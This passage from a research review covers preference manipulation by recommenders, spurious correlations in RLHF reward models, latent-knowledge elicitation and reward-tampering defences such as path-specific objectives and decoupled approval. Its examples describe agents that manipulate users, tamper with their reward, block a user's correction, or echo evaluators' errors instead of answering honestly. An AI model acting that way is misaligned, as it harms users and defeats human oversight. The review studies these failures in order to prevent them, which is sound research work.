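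The agent also has to predict answers to questions that nobody will ask. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at this with simulated users. They trained a network on logs of past recommendations and choices, then used it to predict how preferences would develop under a recommender that showed items at random, which they used as a stand-in for having no recommender.

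A recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement but −1.09 when judged by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. Also rewarding it for satisfying users' initial preferences and these counterfactual preferences changed the scores to 5.28 and 4.57. Training on the network's predictions instead of the simulated users themselves worked about as well, with scores of 5.48 and 4.43.

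The network was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated the engagement-only recommender's score under the counterfactual preferences at 2.05, when the true score was −1.09, although it still ranked that recommender below the better one overall. The researchers could detect this error because they had specified the users' preferences. With real users, they would see only choices and would have to assume how preferences lead to them. They had also designed the simulation so that it rewarded manipulation.

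Even if the estimate is perfect, people lose some control over the agent. If Ann changes the task today for a reason that would not have arisen under the default, the repaired agent has no reason to follow her new instruction. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is not useful when people need to control the agent in the actual world. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This seems to me the most serious objection to relying on the repair alone, because designers mostly want to correct an agent when they have failed to foresee something.

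### Whose preferences count when people change

So far Ann and Bob have had fixed opinions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models each person as having a cognitive state that the system's actions can change. This state covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and it determines how she scores each of the system's actions.

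In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a user to conspiracy theories. The user initially scores exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead. No policy is best by both his original and his later preferences, since he at first wants never to be exposed and after conversion wants always to be. They point out that the same mathematics can describe a story in which the influence looks desirable, so the model alone doesn't always determine the correct objective.

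They compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Pays the system to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores everything she objected to earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in her starting views |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
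| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how she develops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, one step at a time | Misses delayed costs, such as clickbait eroding trust |
| Privileged | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often permits only inaction |

The natural-shifts objective applies the counterfactual repair to changing preferences by scoring the system against the preferences the person would have had without it. The system can't affect that standard, but it can still affect the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. A system with this objective pushes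 him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though his new preferences rate that life at −10 per step.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, permits a policy only if every reachable version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it picks one for which any alternative that one version would rate higher, another would rate lower. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues concede this for examples like the conspiracy theorist, where the two versions of the person disagree about everything. ParetoUD still allows influence that all versions welcome, which may be enough for some tutoring.

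People also change without any help from AI. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked over 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair about 6% to 20% of the time. Some seemed to be simplifying their rule for deciding, and others seemed to be answering inconsistently. So "what she would have said" may not be a single answer, even under a well-chosen default. (A later section takes up errors in preference data that no agent has influenced.)

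### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, argue against tying AI systems to people's existing values. In their simulation, each person has an assistant that pulls them towards a running average of their past values. When social conditions change, a strong pull stops people from adapting. People also use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so they may keep relying on it even as both become poorly adapted to their surroundings. The researchers build much of this conclusion into the model by defining stronger alignment as a stronger pull towards past values and assuming that each set of social conditions has a best set of values.

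Their review of experiments offers more direct support. In one study, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is the conspiracy example in reverse, and many people would welcome it. A system required to leave its users' views unchanged could not have this effect.

Tomašev and colleagues also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes weighing together the values of a person's past, present and future selves. This avoids freezing the person's values, but if a system can shape the future self, giving that self any weight can bring back the incentive to do so.

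Kanwal and Tran would permit influence up to a limit. They choose a baseline policy π₀ and measure how far the system moves a person's preferences θ from where the baseline would have left them:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d is a measure of distance and E_π is the expected value under the system's policy π. The total of Δ over time must stay within a budget B, and no single Δ may exceed a cap. The baseline can vary with the setting. For a tutoring system, it might be a human tutor instead of no tutor at all, so that ordinary learning would not use up the budget.

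This budget is more flexible than a ban, and it doesn't require agreement on which self is the real one. But it counts a move towards better-informed views the same as an equally large move towards worse ones. The formula also compares only averages. If preferences are points on a political scale and a system is equally likely to push a moderate user to either extreme, her expected position doesn't change and Δ is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this, because it compares the whole distribution of ways a person might develop.

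Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the budget and the baseline for others to choose, and report no experiments. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. In those cases a system might have to change someone's preferences to preserve their agency, and designers would first have to decide which changes count as improvements.

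## Separating what people value from what merely accompanies their answers

A system can learn the wrong thing from people's choices even if it has done nothing to influence those choices. If good answers also tend to be long, the choices could mean that people like good answers or that they like long ones. A system that learns the second explanation will pad its answers.

### From choices to scores

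To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually show people a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model r, which gives each answer a score. The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores to choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high-scoring answers.

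This last step produces answers that nobody has judged, often with some feature more pronounced than in the data. The reward model therefore has to predict how a person would have judged an answer if only that feature had been different, which is a causal question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the person's choice as the outcome. They write L(x; y, y′) for the choice a person would make if shown prompt x and answers y and y′. Each person sees only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so almost all of these outcomes are never observed.

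Suppose every pair in a dataset contains one correct, long answer and one wrong, short answer, and people choose the correct one 88% of the time. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let l be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The table gives the chance each reward model assigns to the first answer.

| Comparison | Model A: r = 2c | Model B: r = 2l |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and long, against wrong and short (the only kind in the data) | 88% | 88% |
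| Correct and short, against correct and long | 50% | 12% |
| Correct and short, against wrong and long | 88% | 12% |

Both models fit the data equally well, and so does r = c + l. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not help distinguish them, because the models give different results only when length changes and correctness doesn't, or the other way round. If training produces model B, the result is causal misidentification, in which the reward model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the one people care about.

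### What the data must contain

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list conditions under which recorded choices do reveal what people would choose:

1. Consistency: the recorded choice is the one that the person would make on seeing that pair.
2. Unconfoundedness: nothing unobserved influences both which texts a person sees and how she judges them.
3. Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

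The third condition can't be met for text, since most possible answers will never appear in any dataset. Two conditions on features replace it. Latent sufficiency requires that some set of features, such as truthfulness and style, determines the reward. Latent positivity, or overlap, requires that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. We can then predict the choice between two new answers from the average choice between old answers with the same features. The toy dataset lacks overlap because it contains no short correct answers.

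Real features are rarely that tightly linked, but weaker correlations also cause problems. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the "true" reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. They trained reward models on 15,000 pairs of answers each, varying how strongly the two features were correlated. They tested each model on new pairs like those in training, and on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

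| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder even without any correlation, so correlation explains only part of the gap, which grows from 4.8 points to 9.8. Ordinary test accuracy barely changes, so a developer who checked only that would miss the problem. The gap grows because correlation leaves fewer conflicting pairs, which are the informative examples. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation, so it falls from half at ρ = 0 to 14% at ρ = 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63.

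Confounding can arise when a trait of the people judging answers affects both what they ask and what they prefer. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask specialised questions and to like the jargon-filled answers they get. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour jargon for everyone who asks such questions. This happens easily when people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves.

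To study this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. In one part of the dataset, people judged answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness. In the other, people wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour and judged the answers for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as a harmlessness judgement on an ordinary request. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the judge's objective matched the type of prompt, then test on mismatched cases only.

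| Objective matches prompt type in training | One network | Separate scoring for each objective | Separate scoring plus adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversary is an extra network trained to predict the judge's objective from the reward model's internal representation of the text. The reward model is trained to make that prediction fail, so it learns to discard information about the type of prompt. This helps as long as some mismatched examples remain. When none do, all three designs perform only slightly better than chance. The experiment also gave every model each judge's objective, which developers usually don't know.

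Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend changing how developers collect data, for example by assigning prompts at random, asking people for their reasons, or showing them pairs of answers that differ in one feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tries a cheaper version, in which a language model writes pairs that differ mainly in one relevant attribute. Since this rewriting can change other things by accident, the method also pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie. Training on these ties discourages a reward model from scoring an irrelevant answer higher because it has bullet points.

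### Penalising dependence on length

If developers can't collect the missing comparisons, they can try to train the reward model to ignore features that should not matter, such as length. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines this goal. Let Z be such a feature, and let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have been with Z set to z. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′.

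Nobody observes the same answer at two lengths, so training can't enforce this directly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, enforce a consequence of it that ordinary data can show, namely that scores are statistically independent of Z. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] + λ Σ MMD(P_m(r), P_m′(r)).

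Here y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l is the one she rejected. P_m(r) is the distribution of scores in bin m, and the sum runs over pairs of bins. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose that among both long and short answers, half are about recipes and half are about history. A reward model gives 1 to long recipe answers and short history answers, and 0 to the rest. Half the answers of each length then score 1, so the penalty is zero, yet switching any answer between long and short changes its score. Veitch and colleagues give two reasons for this gap. The first, which this example shows, is that invariance concerns individual cases while independence concerns whole distributions. The second is that independence can hold by coincidence,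 for example when the causal graph omits a common cause of Z and the text.

Even the claim that independence is necessary depends on the causal graph. Its derivation assumed that length and correctness have no common cause, but a writer's care could easily affect both. In the toy example, model A looks only at correctness, so it is invariant to length. It still incurs the full penalty, because it gives every long answer 2 and every short answer 0. Models A and B give identical scores throughout that dataset, so no penalty computed from it can distinguish them, and a strong one would suppress correctness along with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content.

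Veitch and colleagues also prove that different causal structures call for different penalties. If the text causes the label and a common cause links the label to Z, an invariant model's scores are independent of Z overall. If the label causes the text, as a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes her review, the scores are independent of Z only among items with the same label. Wang and colleagues tested both penalties, applying the conditional one separately to chosen and rejected answers. They used each reward model to train Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight language model.

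| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which all 50 sampled answers contained "Yes, you are right." | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Bias when a Yelp review mentions price (0 is best) | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Bias when a film review mentions music (0 is best) | 13.5 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy on film reviews that mention music | 74.0% | 88.4% | 55.7% |
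| Average effect of gender, race and age on decisions | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

For the first row, the researchers put the phrase before 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. The user's suggested answer was always correct, so the test measures a verbal habit more than a willingness to endorse falsehoods. For the review tests, they altered the data so that every positive review mentioned a particular topic. The last row comes from hypothetical decisions such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant.

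The penalties reduced bias in every row that measures it, but neither version was consistently better. The conditional penalty removed most of the bias about music but also made the classifier little better than chance. On length, both versions had higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a simple length penalty, and stronger regularisation moved shorter answers up the rankings. These results show less reliance on length, but some may remain.

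### Changing one feature at a time

Measuring what is left requires answers that differ in only one attribute. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite each answer with one attribute changed. The model tends to make other changes too, such as fixing typos, so *RATE* has it rewrite the result to restore the original attribute, then compares the two rewrites.

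In one test, typos were added only to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and still −5.6 when that version was rewritten to begin with a vowel again. The vowel therefore had no effect, and the two-point difference came from the typos, which the first rewrite had removed. Comparing only the original with the first rewrite would have wrongly attributed the difference to the vowel.

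Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggests. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. A reward model designed to correct the length bias of an earlier one had improved less than it seemed, and may have started to penalise complexity. The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions. This is doubtful for length if expanding an answer adds detail and shortening it removes some.

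Work from 2026 also finds that removing one bias can leave others in place or strengthen them. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated features, penalising one shifts optimisation to the others. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction to one reward model's scores raised their rank correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44, while three other comparisons showed no significant change. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead adjusts neurons associated with five biases at once, and tests this on two small reward models.

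Other methods don't require developers to name the unwanted features. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split a model's representation of an answer into two parts and use only the first to compute the score. An adversary tries to predict people's choices from the second part, and training removes whatever allows the adversary to succeed. When the researchers attached a stock opening phrase to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, while theirs fell by 1.7 points, to 70.6%. On unfamiliar maths problems without the planted phrase, their model had a smaller advantage, with 85.6% accuracy compared with 83.0% for the ordinary model.

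Yang and colleagues call the first part causal, but the training objective selects for whatever predicts choices. Length predicts choices well in the toy data, so it could end up in the first part. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that the name would be justified under certain conditions when nobody can specify the unwanted features. Among other conditions, every judge must respond to all the features that matter, and no irrelevant feature may influence every judge. The features that influence all judges are then the ones that matter. If everyone has a weakness for long answers, the method can't distinguish that weakness from a value.

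### When the judges cannot check the answer

Developers could repair the toy dataset by asking people to compare short correct answers with long wrong ones, if those people can tell which answers are correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers questions where people can't tell. Eliciting latent knowledge means training an AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021.

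The main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same measurements. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so the system may be able to infer it. In the causal influence diagram, arrows run from sunshine to the measurements but not from sunshine to the utility, because developers can't base rewards on something they don't observe.

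An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the system's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the environment, truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem enough to produce honesty.

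But evaluators can only reward answers that they judge to be true. If they make mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, the best-scoring policy is to repeat those mistakes. Friedl and colleagues call a system that gives the answers its evaluator would endorse an evaluation simulator. Their impossibility theorem says that training can produce one even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. The proof is short:

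1. Compare two goals, giving the answer that is most probably true and giving the answer that the evaluator will judge true.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so both goals recommend the same answers there.
3. A system that pursues the second goal everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training.
4. If the training method is indifferent between systems that perform perfectly in training, it may produce this one.
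5. In some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong, and there the system gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess.

Suppose the evaluators infer sunshine from the measurements and are right on every training day. On those days, an honest system and an evaluation simulator give identical answers. Later, a thermometer breaks and shows high temperatures under thick cloud. The system has information about the fault, but the evaluators don't. An honest system now answers that it is overcast, while an evaluation simulator answers that it is sunny.

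This is the problem of models A and B again, with "true" in place of "correct" and "judged true" in place of "long". Telling the two models apart would require comparing a true answer that evaluators think is false with a false answer they think is true. Unlike short correct answers, these examples can't come from the evaluators, who would label the true answer false and the false answer true.

The proof depends on step 4. The abstract of Friedl and colleagues' paper states the result for any feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour, but the formal theorem also requires indifference, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce either system. Feedback on behaviour can't favour either system, because both behave the same way. The learning algorithm still might favour the honest one, for instance if honest answers are simpler for a network to compute than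 predictions of an evaluator's opinion, but it might also favour the simulator. The theorem shows that a dishonest result is possible but gives no probability for it, so it doesn't show that such training usually fails.

The theorem also does not rule out training that uses information about how a system computes its answers. Two systems may give identical answers but compute them differently, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which analyse a network's internal workings, to provide feedback. This would require a reliable way to identify beliefs inside a network, and they note that AI systems may not have interpretable beliefs. Developers can also improve the evaluator, for example by installing a sunshine sensor. The theorem no longer applies if the evaluator is right in every situation, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever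 be directly observable.

Friedl and colleagues say the result also covers systems that only make predictions and do not act as agents. Their framework assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. A very advanced system might use different ones, and it is then unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something its model of the world does not represent.

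## Training an agent to ignore its influence on protected variables

A recommender that knows its users' tastes perfectly can still get more clicks by changing them. Its designers could penalise harmful changes, but they would have to specify which tastes are harmful. In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues avoid that task by training the agent on a score that omits whatever it gains by changing people's tastes, so it has no incentive to push those tastes in any direction.

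### Leaving one path out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Political beliefs may be delicate, since it could be unethical to rank them. In other cases, such as the market price of an asset, the law forbids deliberate influence. Some rewards are also unenforceable. For example, if the variable is the program that computes the agent's reward, the agent can rewrite the program to remove the penalty for doing so.

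The agent is allowed to change delicate variables. A news recommender, for example, may change people's beliefs by informing them, but it should get no credit for the clicks that the changed beliefs produce.

Let Z be the delicate variable, U the utility, and ā a default action. An ordinary agent picks the action a with the highest expected U_a. An agent with a path-specific objective instead maximises

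E[U_{a, Z_ā}],

which is the expected utility if the agent took action a but Z had the value it would have had under ā. The proof that this removes the incentive to control Z uses the diagram test for instrumental control incentives.

1. Change the model so that every equation that used Z uses Z_ā instead. In the changed model, action a produces the utility U_{a, Z_ā}.
2. An agent that maximises the path-specific objective in the real environment therefore chooses exactly as an ordinary agent would in the changed model.
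3. In the changed model, the action cannot affect the value of Z that enters the utility. So no directed path runs from the action through Z to the utility.
4. Without such a path, there is no instrumental control incentive on Z.

The proof requires only that the estimate of Z_ā not depend on the action, so the estimate can be inaccurate. A bad estimate can make the agent choose badly, but it can't give the agent a reason to influence Z. If the agent acts repeatedly, the designer scores one action at a time, assumes some policy for the later ones, and cuts the arrows through which any of these actions could affect Z.

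In the recommender example, Z is the user's opinion. With the apolitical post as the default, the political post scores 0.35 and the apolitical post scores 0.47, so the agent stops polarising its users. The result depends on which default is chosen.

| Default | Users polarised under the default | Score of political post | Score of apolitical post | Agent shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical post | 10% | 0.35 | 0.47 | Apolitical |
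| Coin toss between them | 35% | 0.475 | 0.395 | Political |
| Political post | 60% | 0.60 | 0.32 | Political |

The agent gets no credit for polarising users in any of these rows. But in the last two it shows the political post, which polarises 60% of users, because it plans as if many of them would be polarised anyway. With these click rates, it switches to the political post once the default would polarise more than 25% of users. A default that sounds neutral, such as choosing at random, can therefore still lead the agent to polarise users.

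### Estimating what would have happened to the variable

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate variable would have developed.

| Method | What replaces the real value of Z | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Its value if the agent had followed a trusted policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | Its value according to a rule for how it usually develops | Knowledge of its usual development |
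| Fixed state | Its value at the start | A record of that value, and little natural change |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as shortcuts.

A frozen preference model is a fixed-state method. In the paper that introduced the incentive tests, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for her real clicks. Changing her opinions then has no effect on the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, so it tries to show her things she would like.

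This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. Suppose developers train it on people who have already seen the political post, 60% of whom are polarised. It will predict a click rate of 0.60 for political posts and 0.32 for apolitical ones, and the recommender will show everyone political posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post when users see it on its own. Even a correct frozen model goes out of date. It can also lock in views that the user would have outgrown, as Carroll and colleagues warned about initial preferences in general.

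A deeper problem with the policy baseline is that experiments often can't determine the path-specific score. Suppose that half of all users have a long session after seeing either post. A long session changes a user's opinion, and she clicks only if she has both a long session and a changed opinion. In an experiment, each post gets a click rate of 50%.

To score the political post, we need to know two sessions for each user. We use the session she would have after the political post for the direct effect on clicks, and the session she would have after the apolitical post for the effect on her opinion. If the same users have long sessions after either post, the score is 0.5. If the users who have long sessions after the political post are exactly those who would have left after the apolitical one, the score is 0. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because each user's session follows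 only one of the posts.

Session length is a "recanting witness" here, a variable that the calculation requires to take two values at once. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved that a path-specific effect can be identified from data if and only if there is no recanting witness, under standard independence assumptions and without hidden variables. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes the same contradiction in studies that divide a treatment's effect among several paths.

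Recanting witnesses are normal for an agent that acts over time, because most of its actions affect both its immediate reward and the later values of the delicate variable. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that beyond a single time step, designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Designers also need to observe the delicate variable at least partly, which is hard when it is a belief.

### When removing the incentive is not enough

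Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two small simulations. In one, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. The intended reward subtracts 11 for pushing. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person always stayed on the path.

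| Agent | Its own expected reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent takes the long path. In the last row, it sometimes pushes the person by accident and then takes the short path because the way is now clear. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but nothing in the objective gives the agent a reason to help the person out of the river.

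The other simulation, borrowed from David Krueger and colleagues, had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who got good recommendations visited more often, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. The simulation trained 20 recommenders side by side and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best, which favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable. The path-specific versions instead copied the recommenders that would have scored best if users' preferences had followed their natural course.

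Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating that course slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

This simulation violates a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A variable is stable if an agent with no motive to influence it is unlikely to do it much harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Users' opinions are also unstable in the earlier variant of the recommender example, where opinions don't affect clicks on political posts. The path-specific agent still shows the political post and polarises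 users as a side effect.

One bad outcome shows that a variable is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think independently even when many others try to influence them. They also admit that the content a user finds most interesting could radicalise her. For recommenders, I expect this possibility to matter more than the choice between the three estimates, because none of them would prevent that harm.

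In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane and Ward (2023) tried the method on deception in two simple games, by removing the paths that give an agent a reason to deceive. Another possible use is when the delicate variable is software, such as the program that computes the agent's own reward, because stability may be easier to achieve there.

### Tampering with the reward

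*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines agents that interfere with the process that produces their reward. An agent might rewrite its reward function or interfere with the feedback people use to update it, for example by replacing the manufacturer's wireless updates with its own. It might also corrupt the function's inputs, like a self-driving car that finds a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived. Tampering differs from exploiting a badly written reward function, which an agent can do without altering the reward process.

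Their running example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain tiles.

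| Agent | What it maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reward under whatever settings apply later | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything |
| Current reward, considering changes | Reward under today's settings, knowing that its later actions will follow later settings | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | Reward under today's settings, as if they would govern all its later actions | Passes the user, who corrects it, and collects diamonds |
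| Direct learning | Reward under the settings the user really wants, inferred from the user's feedback | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward | Reward under the settings the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

Both current-reward agents judge future events by the present reward function, so neither gains by changing that function to give higher rewards. But the agent that considers changes expects a corrected version of itself to stop collecting rocks, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. The agent that ignores changes has no reason to prevent or cause the correction. (A later section applies the same kind of indifference to stop buttons.) It gets the right settings in this grid because the user is on its route. It also plans badly for changes, and may push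 rocks into the goal area only to remove them after a correction.

Whether an agent accounts for changes or ignores them may depend on its learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, account for changes. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will next take the action it currently rates best, may ignore them.

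The last two agents use uninfluenceable learning, so they can plan for corrections without gaining from manipulating them. They may still want more information, and Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could forcefully interrogate the user to get it. The counterfactual agent can also disregard a real correction, such as Ann's new instruction in the earlier example, and so can a direct learner that judges the correction uninformative. As a compromise, the paper suggests an agent that uses uninfluenceable learning but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace it without giving the agent a reason to resist.

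The guarantees depend on some easily missed assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

None of this prevents the agent from corrupting the reward function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, and a reward function that counts visible diamonds will count the pictures too. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can still keep track of where the real diamonds are, so the picture need not increase the number of diamonds it believes it has collected.

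For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One version of the agent might encode 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might encode it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function still using the first encoding would then reward the opposite of what it should. Reading beliefs out of a large neural network is the same unsolved problem that makes it hard to train systems to report what they know.

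### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) starts from the fact that feedback on an action usually arrives after the action has had a chance to corrupt it. Suppose a supervisor rates working at 1 and pressing a button at 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. The agent then gets 10 for pressing the button and 1 for working.

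In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only about the one it asked about. If it presses the button half the time, the average feedback is 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about pressing, and this one-point gap stays the same however often it presses the button.

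In the version of the algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly, the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

Here k is the action asked about, δ(k) is the supervisor's true rating, c is the corruption caused by the action taken, and ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more probable. The expectation factors because the agent draws the two actions independently. The last factor is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Corruption therefore does not change the average update.

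Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
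| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

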